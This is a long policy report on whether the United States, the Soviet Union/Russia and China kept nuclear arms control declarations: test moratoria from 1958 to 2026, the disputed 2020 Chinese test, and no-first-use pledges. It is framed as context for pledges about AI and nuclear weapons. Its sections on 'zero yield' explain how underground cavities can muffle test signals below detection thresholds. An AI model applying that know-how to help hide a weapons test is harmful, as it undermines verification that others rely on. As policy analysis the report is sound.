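# Great-power arms control declarations: which were kept, which were broken, and what that implies for a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons

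## What an arms control declaration is, and how to tell whether it was kept

An arms control declaration is a government's public promise about its weapons. It creates no legal obligation, and the government can withdraw it at will. Diplomats also call it a political commitment. Since the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union (and later Russia) and China have made such promises about nuclear tests, the first use of nuclear weapons, germ weapons, missile numbers and the aiming of missiles. Inspectors did not check most of them. Nuclear powers have more recently declared that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. How much to rely on those declarations depends in part on whether governments kept the older promises.

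Arms control is broader than disarmament. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue for members of the US Congress, defines it as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. This definition covers treaties, informal arrangements, and restraints that a state takes on alone.

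### Forms of commitment and what they cost to leave

The loosest form is the unilateral statement, in which one government announces what it will or will not do and can quickly end the commitment with another announcement. A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, usually for a set time or for as long as others do the same. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared one on nuclear tests in July 1985, to run until the following January and longer if the United States stopped testing too. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that governments can take such steps fast and without negotiation.

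In a joint statement, two or more governments endorse the same text. Leaving takes no legal step here either, but a leader who leaves has to contradict a text that he or a predecessor approved. With reciprocal unilateral measures, each state announces its own steps and invites the other side to match them, without a negotiated text. The Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998), at Stanford, studied these measures as a substitute for treaties in 1990 and 1991, when cuts could go faster than treaty talks but the two sides still had to coordinate. A state that backs out risks the other side doing the same, but usually faces no further penalty.

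Treaties create obligations in international law, though a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has a lighter obligation. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. China, Russia and the United States have all signed, and as the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* explains, signatories must not act against the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory can end that duty under the law of treaties by making clear that it does not intend to join.

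A state must normally give formal notice before leaving a treaty in force, whether or not the treaty provides for inspections. On 13 December 2001, as the Carnegie Endowment (2002) recounted, President George W. Bush declared that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, within six months. Where a treaty does provide for inspections, a state that leaves can no longer inspect the other side's forces. Even so, the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty on long-range weapons in 2023. Few treaties contain specific remedies for a breach, the Acronym Institute notes, so the injured side can do little beyond leaving as well or imposing sanctions.

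Governments often choose a weaker form on purpose. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, says they do so to avoid a visible national pledge, get round the obstacles to ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, or keep room to change or renounce the deal later. The legal scholar Guzman finds this puzzling, since a state that leaves out monitoring makes its own promise less believable. Sometimes the only reason is deadlock at home. When arms treaties stalled in the Russian Duma and the US Senate in the 1990s, Bunn and Rhinelander (1997) looked to reciprocal unilateral measures, political commitments and executive agreements as ways round both chambers. But if no legislature approved a promise, a leader's successor can drop it without asking one.

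The legal distinction between treaties and political commitments is not clear-cut. The U.S. Department of State, in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), reserves "violation" and "compliance" for treaties and uses "adherence" for political commitments, which it regards as not binding under international law. Lipson, however, observes that international lawyers treat virtually all commitments between states, even oral ones, as binding. No court can reliably enforce either kind against a great power, so the practical difference is that a government stakes more of its reputation, and does so more clearly, on a treaty.

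Treaties without verification, and treaties not yet in force, belong in a comparison with declarations because in each case the other side has only a promise and whatever it can find out for itself. These treaties also help separate the effect of legal force from that of inspection, which usually come together. If binding bans without inspectors are kept no more often than bare statements, legal force alone adds little.

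### What the other side can see

Verification means agreed ways of checking compliance, such as inspections, data exchanges and monitoring stations. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, used to check other states without their help. The phrase entered arms control with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American-Soviet negotiations that began in 1969, partly as a discreet way to refer to spy satellites. For most declarations, states have only national technical means. Satellites are good at counting large, stationary objects such as missile silos, and seismic stations detect large explosions. Neither reveals much about warheads in a bunker, experiments inside a laboratory or the settings of a computer.

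A state can also volunteer evidence of its compliance without negotiating the terms, which Bidgood and Revill call demonstrative verification. After President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks in public view and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted site. Senior figures at the Russian Academy of Sciences later suggested that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances whatever the United States did. A government that shows visitors a closed plant has no comparable way to show them that it has no other.

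Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s support his argument. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics held back an effective response to those that officials knew of or suspected. Two US aircraft carriers also exceeded the 33,000-ton limit, at nearly 36,000 tons each.

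### Five outcomes

A pledge can end in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What it means | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The state did what it promised for as long as the promise stood | The United States halted nuclear explosive tests in 1992 and carried out none in the following three decades |
| Openly withdrawn | The state announced that it would stop | Washington gave notice in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
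| Secretly broken | The state acted against its promise while professing to keep it | The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and hid a large weapons programme |
| Kept in letter but emptied of effect | Conduct matched the words and the military position stayed much as it was | In 1994 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but crews can restore the targets within minutes |
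| Impossible to determine | The evidence does not settle the matter | Washington says that China conducted a small nuclear test in 2020, and China denies it |

Placing a case in the last row does not imply that the state broke its declaration. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that the international monitoring network registered two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test. The network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the U.S. charge. The test ban treaty provides tools for smaller explosions, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force.

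Open withdrawal and secret breach may leave the same weapons in the same places, but open withdrawal gives a rival time to rearm, reopen talks or release itself from its own commitments. After a secret breach, the rival keeps restraining itself in return for something it is no longer getting, while the cheating state builds a lead. Discovery then damages trust in other agreements too, because the rival has to ask which other promises were false. An open withdrawal can still be unwise, and it shows that the promise lasted only while it suited the government that made it, but it is not deceit, whether that government is in Washington, Moscow or Beijing.

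### Can a free promise mean anything?

When governments can make and break a promise without losing anything, both those that intend to keep it and those that intend to cheat will make it, since both gain from looking peaceful. A listener therefore can't learn from the promise which kind of government is making it. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and on a strict reading most arms control declarations would qualify.

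The usual reply is that leaders can do things to make their words more believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, which in arms control could mean scrapping weapons. Or he can tie his own hands by committing himself so publicly that audiences at home will punish him if he does not follow through. The political scientist Slantchev adds that military actions often do both at once. He also reports a common view that democratic leaders send more believable signals because politics in a democracy is an open contest. If so, American pledges should have held better than Soviet or Chinese ones, and we can check this against the record. However, audiences at home can only punish a broken pledge if they notice it, and few voters follow missile settings.

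A state that breaks its declaration may also lose the trust of allies and negotiating partners. Lipson remarks that a state with a poor reputation for keeping its promises has little to lose by breaking another, so concern for reputation is weakest in the states where others most need it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even cheap talk between adversaries can change how they read each other's intentions. In his model, a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but it can also seek allies, build arms or strike first. A government that sounds hostile may therefore provoke a response that harms it, which is a good reason to take threats seriously. There is less reason to believe reassurances, because a state that means to cheat has every motive to offer them.

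States choose which agreements to sign, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they signed easy ones. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. They propose measuring an agreement's depth, which is how far the agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise.

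By that measure, the nuclear agreements of the 1970s were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement froze launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. Its 1979 successor, SALT II, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. Later treaties required larger cuts. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, reduced the warheads it counted by about 40 percent, though Downs and colleagues hesitate to credit the treaty because the system that had built the Soviet arsenal was disappearing.

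Scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school interpret the same record more hopefully. They think states mostly comply without any threat of punishment, and that breaches come from vague wording, limited capacity to comply or changed circumstances. That may well be true of ordinary treaties, but it does not explain a secret weapons programme well, because such a programme takes planning and money.

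A stricter test than whether a state kept its word is whether it would have acted differently without the pledge. Nobody can observe that directly, so Downs and colleagues suggest two admittedly crude baselines, the state of affairs at signature and the trend of the preceding years. The timing of a pledge is also evidence. Some in Washington dismissed Gorbachev's 1985 nuclear testing moratorium as an empty gesture because they believed the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. But he renewed it several times while the United States kept testing, and a halt that long is harder to explain as a convenient pause.

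A pledge that fails this test can still be useful. It may record a decision already made and let others learn of it sooner. In the study by Bidgood and Revill, Rabia Akhtar makes a similar case about India and Pakistan, where she values unilateral steps because they gain time and create "pockets of predictability". But such a pledge constrains nobody, and it will probably last only as long as the interest behind it.

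### Reading the record

Some secret breaches may never have come to light, so "kept" can only mean that nobody has shown that the declaration was broken. This weakness in the evidence matters most where a breach would be easy to hide.

Accusations tend to come from a rival. The State Department's yearly compliance report is among the fullest public sources and separates findings of violation from "concerns", but it is one party's account. The 2025 edition examines other states' adherence to political commitments as well as their compliance with treaties, but its stated scope for the United States covers only compliance with agreements, where it reports no problems. Some of the evidence is in classified annexes. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that an earlier edition assigned blame while offering little evidence.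 Chinese officials called the 2026 testing charge a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. A charge can be true even if the accuser has a motive for making it, but the motive is a reason to look for confirmation from someone else.

The remaining weakness is selection, because states most readily renounce what they do not want to do anyway. Bidgood and Revill find that unilateral initiatives seem more viable once weapons development or production has levelled off, which is when states lose least by restraint. A long list of kept promises would therefore be little evidence of whether states would keep a new promise to give up something useful.

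To keep these problems in view, this report asks five questions about every case. First, what exactly did the state promise? Even this can be unclear. After New START expired in February 2026, Russia said it would hold its strategic forces steady if the United States did, but a senior American official, quoted by Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, said of a reported informal deal, "I know of no such agreement". Second, who could have seen a breach, and how? Third, what would the state have gained from one? A pledge is a hard test of a state's word if nobody could check it and breaking it would have brought a real advantage, but it is hardly a test if the state only promised not to do something pointless. Fourth, what did the state then do, as far as outsiders know? Fifth, did it act that way because of the promise, because it feared the response, or because it had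 no interest in doing otherwise?

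## Promises not to test nuclear weapons, 1958 to 2026

A large nuclear explosion sends seismic waves around the world, and one in the open air also scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. A government that promises to stop such tests can expect its rivals to notice if it starts again, but very small underground explosions might go unnoticed. The large tests of the past seventy years are no longer in dispute, while several accusations about small ones remain unresolved.

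### The first moratorium, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. This added to the pressure on Washington, which already faced public anger over radioactive fallout, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). President Dwight Eisenhower was sceptical, pointing out in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1958) that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually intense series of tests. It had also kept the right to test again if the United States carried out a series that Washington had announced long before. The United States did so, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September. Moscow did not break its promise by resuming, but the promise had required it to give up very little.

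Scientists from both sides spent that summer in Geneva working out whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts, which nobody ever built, could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to suspend US testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He also offered to extend the halt a year at a time under a treaty, provided that inspections were working and wider arms control was making progress.

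Concern for America's image had long been one of Eisenhower's motives. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he had told his National Security Council in 1954. Moscow accepted talks and proposed, in a note that the United Nations circulated, to limit them to two or three weeks, but they lasted more than three years.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October 1958. An encyclopedia entry, *Operation Hardtack II*, counts 29 American tests that October, four of them on the last day. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that these tests freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would keep to the suspension for the time being. The Soviet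 Union then stopped testing, and the moratorium took hold without a common text.

Each government continued to set its own terms, and these became less alike. Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months, to the end of 1959, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time magazine reported. On 28 August 1959, the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", according to a statement quoted in The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). The Soviet pledge had no end date and would lapse only if the Western powers resumed testing.

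The American pledge had an end date, 31 December 1959, and Secretary of State Christian Herter advised against setting another. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records his view that officials should privately treat the halt as running from week to week and publicly reserve the right to end it. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, declared that the United States would be free to resume testing after the 31st but would announce any resumption in advance. That promise of notice was the only American commitment throughout 1960. John F. Kennedy promised more when he became president. According to the JFK Library, he pledged not to resume tests in the air and to exhaust diplomacy before testing underground.

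France had never joined the halt. The newspaper report *French Bomb*, from August 1959, quotes French officials saying that the Soviet announcement did not bind them. France exploded four bombs in the atmosphere over Algeria in 1960 and 1961, according to the Nuclear Weapons Databook Project. On 15 May 1961, three weeks after the fourth explosion, the Soviet delegate in Geneva threatened to walk out and resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again, NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks* reported. France did not test again until November.

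On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced that the country would resume nuclear tests. The State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that American officials had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels and were already drafting a reply. The first Soviet test took place on 1 September. The JFK Library counts 31 Soviet tests over the next three months and gives the largest as 58 megatons, though Russian accounts put it nearer 50. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), and the first took place on 15 September. By then Washington had announced ten Soviet explosions. American tests in the atmosphere followed in April 1962.

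### How far the Soviet Union broke its word

The Soviets broke their own pledge of August 1959, which is why they are usually said to have broken the moratorium, though they had signed no agreement. The pledge named one condition for resuming tests, and neither the United States nor Britain had met it.

In its defence, Moscow blamed the French tests in the Sahara, West German rearmament and the policies of what Time quoted it as calling "leading NATO powers". If "the Western Powers" included France, the Soviet pledge had lapsed with the first French bomb in February 1960. The wording does not favour this reading, because France had no earlier tests to resume and the same Soviet statement offered to sign a treaty at once with the American and British governments alone. Soviet conduct does not favour it either, since Moscow let four French explosions pass and then threatened to act only after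 a fifth.

The CIA's estimate *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (7 September 1961) suggests other motives: the Soviet military wanted to develop missile defences and new warheads, and Nikita Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. CIA analysts thought that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to test first and take the blame. When the United States did not test, the leaders decided, probably in late July, to use test sites that crews had been preparing for many months. An adversary wrote this estimate during a crisis, and parts of it are guesswork. Still, the Soviet Union can hardly have prepared such a large series of tests in the last days of August.

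Moscow announced its tests before carrying them out, so it withdrew its pledge openly rather than breaking it secretly. But it gave about a day's notice, while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. Kennedy's advisers also suspected secret Soviet underground tests during the halt. Nobody has shown that there were any, but they could not have been ruled out with the instruments of the time.

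American restraint in these years owed little to any promise. The United States let its main commitment lapse and then carried out no detectable test for another twenty months. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories pressed for tests throughout, while world opinion weighed against testing. The government with the firmer pledge in force tested first.

The United States was, however, setting off very small nuclear reactions in secret. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains why. In June 1959 designers there found that several warheads in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. Normally they would have tested the designs. Instead they fired warhead assemblies containing much less uranium or plutonium than a weapon needs,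 then added a little more each time until a chain reaction began to build. Los Alamos did 35 of these experiments, and its rival laboratory at Livermore did fewer, in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

These experiments did not secretly breach the American pledge, but the case is close because the pledge had never defined a test. Eisenhower approved the preparations in September 1959, while the pledge was still in force, but Los Alamos fired the first shot on 12 January 1960, twelve days after it had expired. His December statement had also mentioned "laboratory-type experimentation". Officials decided that such work was "not a nuclear weapon test". That conclusion suited them, but it was not absurd, since the energies were tiny and the experiments could not prove a new thermonuclear design.

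The experiments also show that important weapons work can stay hidden for years. They went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned them in a 1976 memoir. Los Alamos modified one type of bomb because of the results, and when an American B-52 crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the conventional explosive in a bomb of that type went off without a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt write that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the change.

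The powers then settled for banning the tests they could detect from a distance. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space. It left underground tests legal, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that Moscow had resisted.

### Gorbachev's one-sided halt, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration declined to join, arguing that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons and that nobody could verify a complete ban. The United States carried out more than twenty tests while the Soviet Union did not test. In December 1986 the Soviet Union warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union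 resumed on 26 February.

Moscow ended this halt in a more orderly way than in 1961, keeping to its declared terms and giving about two months' notice. The halt was also a real sacrifice, because the Soviet military lost more than eighteen months of testing while the United States continued to test.

The moratorium failed in its main aim, a matching American halt, but it helped open Soviet territory to foreign instruments. In July 1986 American scientists from a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987, and in 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site. The talks produced verification rules that allowed both governments to ratify a 1974 treaty capping underground tests at 150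 kilotons. Gorbachev was opening the country in many other ways at the time, so the moratorium was only partly responsible.

These measurements also bore on the Reagan administration's earlier charge that Soviet tests had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton cap, which both governments had promised to respect before ratification. The administration had inferred the yields from seismic magnitudes. The hard rock under Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than the ground in Nevada, so a given magnitude there corresponds to a smaller explosion, and most seismologists came to think that the charge rested on a faulty conversion from magnitude to yield. The dispute with China later raised the same problem of estimating yields at a site that outsiders have not calibrated.

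### The halts since 1990 and the 1996 treaty

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990. Gorbachev declared another moratorium a year later, which Russia took over. The United States last tested in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary halt, which President Bill Clinton extended. China exploded its 45th device on 29 July 1996 and announced the same day that it would stop testing from the following day. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, presents the thirty years since as proof of steadiness and restraint.

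That last test completed a programme to develop warheads for a new generation of missiles. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, counts 11 Chinese tests for this purpose between 1990 and 1996. China kept testing after Moscow and Washington had stopped, and stopped when it had what it needed. The United States had carried out well over a thousand tests by 1992 and was turning to computer simulation. Both cases fit Bidgood and Revill's point about weapons development that has levelled off. This does not make the halts worthless. They have held through three decades of changing leaders, but for most of that time none of the three governments had a pressing reason to test.

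The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It remained a signatory and said it would test only if the United States did. Moscow thus openly gave up part of its legal commitment but kept its declaration that it would not test first. No one has established that Russia has tested since.

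On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Some listeners took him to mean explosive tests and others missile flights, and neither the vice-president nor the defense secretary clarified the order. Lewis and Stein, two arms control specialists, noted in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days of the order that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

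Testing "on an equal basis" requires nothing new if other countries are not testing, but it would allow the United States to set off very small explosions if they are secretly doing so, as American officials allege. A return to full-scale tests would probably harm the United States more than it helped. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) for the Defense News article *Experts* expected other countries to follow and use the chance to catch up. China, which has conducted 45 tests, would learn far more from each new one than American scientists would.

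### The charge that China tested in June 2020

Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a Geneva disarmament conference on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang notes that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its duties under the 1996 treaty. In 2019 it had said only that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

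The only public evidence is a faint signal, a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, asked Ben Dando about this. Dando is head of seismology at NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that could neither confirm nor refute the charge. He agreed that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, whereas an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves. But small earthquakes can look like explosions when only one good station records them. Yeaw also spoke of a single explosion,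 although the test-ban monitoring network registered two events twelve seconds apart.

Dando said that an undisguised explosion of this magnitude would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tons of TNT. This is far below the network's threshold of about 500 tons. American officials, however, say that China used decoupling, setting off the device inside a large underground cavity. An explosion in a tight shaft crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong waves. A cavity gives the gas room to expand, which lowers the pressure on the walls, so much less energy passes into the ground.

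A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, found that the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70. The report gave an expected factor of 20 to 40 for rock. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock. The table applies these factors to apparent yields of 10 tons and 30 tons, the latter as an example of "tens of tons".

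| Apparent yield | True yield without a cavity | True yield with a cavity in rock | True yield with a cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 10 tons | 200 to 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 30 tons | 30 tons | 600 to 1,200 tons | 2,100 tons |

The same signal could therefore have come from an earthquake, conventional explosives, a small nuclear explosion, or a much larger one. American officials have described the event as a 10-ton explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If the true yield were 10 tons and a cavity in rock had muffled the blast effectively, the signal would have looked like half a ton or less, which does not fit Dando's estimate. The 10-ton figure makes more sense as the apparent yield.

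Some circumstances support the charge. Satellite images show new construction and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, though PISM notes equally intense building at the Russian and American sites. China is enlarging its arsenal and has little test data. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that he took the claim seriously and that China might have tested to develop low-yield weapons for a limited war. PISM adds that the intelligence dates from the Biden administration and that members of Congress with access to it have not disputed it, though their silence is weak evidence. Yeaw would not say whether the government had any evidence beyond the public seismic data.

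There are other reasons to be cautious about the accusation. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. DiNanno also brought up Trump's testing order immediately before he accused China, which gives some support to China's claim that the accusation was a pretext. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether China has kept its pledge.

### What "zero yield" leaves open

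The governments that negotiated the 1996 treaty understood it to forbid any explosion, however small, that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. This is called the "zero-yield" standard. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists blow up a small amount of plutonium without starting such a reaction. With slightly more plutonium, the same experiment would violate the treaty, although the extra energy released may be less than that of a pound of explosive.

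Governments have not always drawn the line there. Thorn and Westervelt report that when the Carter administration was negotiating over a test ban in the late 1970s, American officials wanted to allow experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds of TNT. The Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 that went supercritical would be forbidden by the present standard, though no treaty forbade them at the time. The United States now accuses Russia and China of conducting supercritical tests.

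No seismic network can verify a limit of zero. The largest of those Los Alamos experiments was more than two million times weaker than a 500-ton explosion. In the wide range between the two, a government can test and deny it, and a rival can make an accusation that nobody can disprove. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, whom Liang cites, think that records of past explosions could let the network detect new ones at known test sites down to a few tons or less. But testing in a cavity could in theory hide many kilotons from a network with a 500-ton threshold, though a bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity and digging it may attract attention. Even a signal that instruments detect may be too weak to identify, as in 2020.

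How much a state could gain by cheating depends on the yield of its test. The National Academies found that an experiment just above criticality helps with safety and with some simple fission designs. Explosions of up to 100 tons could help to develop low-yield weapons without thermonuclear boosting, the small fusion reaction that raises the power of most modern warheads. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could improve its implosion designs and prove compact warheads. So the hardest breaches to detect are also the least useful, but a well-hidden test of several hundred tons would still be valuable.

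The same uncertainty makes American conduct hard to check. A seismologist abroad cannot tell whether an experiment in a Nevada tunnel stays subcritical. NPR journalists visited the tunnels in 2024, but a visitor without instruments there during an experiment has to rely on the staff's account.

On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty discuss ways to detect tests of any yield. On 30 September American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

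The United States had also been talking quietly with China about the 2020 event and China's growing arsenal, officials told the Wall Street Journal in late September. CNN reported on 6 October that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and perhaps test sites. A CNN source said China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that the contacts were informal and preliminary, and that Reuters could not verify CNN's report. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association on 9 October that China had not proposed any such visits.

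The day before, at the United Nations, Yeaw had repeated the charge against China and a contested American assessment that Russia had also tested in secret. The US mission advertised his talk with the claim that the norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomats called his presentation confrontational. But he accepted that all five powers had agreed on the zero-yield standard, so they disagree about what each has done and how the others could know. Visits would probably come too late to settle what happened in 2020, but instruments close to the tunnels could detect explosions far below 500 tons. That would make it harder to hide a new test and would help a country rebut a false accusation.

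## Soviet and Chinese pledges not to use nuclear weapons first

A no-first-use pledge is a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. China made the pledge in 1964 and has repeated it ever since. The Soviet Union made it in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. No government could hide a breach, so detecting one would not take the investigation that disputed nuclear tests did. But nobody can learn in peacetime whether a government would keep the promise in a war it was losing, so outsiders have to judge from its war plans, its exercises and the way it builds and stores its weapons.

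### The Soviet pledge, 1982 to 1993

On 15 June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read a message from Leonid Brezhnev to a special session of the United Nations General Assembly. The message committed the Soviet Union, with immediate effect, not to use nuclear weapons first (Brezhnev 1982, *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*). The Kremlin had said this before, but never as a public vow in an international forum, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* (1982). Brezhnev asked the other nuclear powers to follow but did not make his own promise depend on it. He did leave himself some room by adding that Soviet policy would "naturally continue to take into account" how the others acted.

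The promise suited Moscow because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had larger armies in Europe than NATO, and NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a conventional attack. If both sides had renounced first use, NATO would have given up far more. Brezhnev himself drew attention to the contrast between the two sides' positions, while large protest movements in Western Europe were campaigning against new American missiles.

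Western intelligence had followed Warsaw Pact exercises for years. A report released by the CIA (1978) describes the usual script, in which tension rises, NATO attacks first and both sides fight with conventional weapons for the first few days. The report also warns against underestimating how willing the Soviets were to use their longer-range nuclear forces against targets in Europe.

Much better evidence came after German unification in 1990, when researchers gained access to about 25,000 surviving files from the East German army's archive. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, found that Warsaw Pact exercises had long assumed an offensive that would reach the English Channel in a few days, and that this assumption changed only gradually. German officials who studied the files concluded that the Pact had planned to use nuclear weapons early in such an offensive.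 The exercises continued to include simulated nuclear strikes until 1990, eight years after Brezhnev's pledge.

These files do not prove that Soviet leaders would have struck first, because armies rehearse many things that their governments never order, and in most of the scripts NATO started the war. But if the pledge had changed Soviet military planning, the change should have appeared in the exercises of the following years.

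Soviet forces also stayed ready to use nuclear weapons at short notice. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that simulated a nuclear attack on the Warsaw Pact. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union responded by putting fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany. The alert included "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". The crews could have been waiting to retaliate, as the pledge allowed, or to strike before NATO did.

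Some retired Soviet staff officers said in interviews after the Cold War that by the 1980s they had hoped to keep a European war conventional because they doubted that anyone could win a nuclear one. They had still planned to use nuclear weapons first if they became sure that NATO was about to do so. That would have broken the 1982 pledge, which made no exception for preempting an attack. Gural writes in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* that Soviet military leaders took no action on the pledge and secretly kept their existing doctrine.

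The Warsaw Pact adopted a more defensive doctrine in May 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev. Its members pledged never to start a war or use nuclear weapons first, as an East German general explained to his head of state in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (Streletz, 1987). By then Gorbachev was changing Soviet defence policy as a whole, so Brezhnev's promise probably deserves little credit for the new doctrine.

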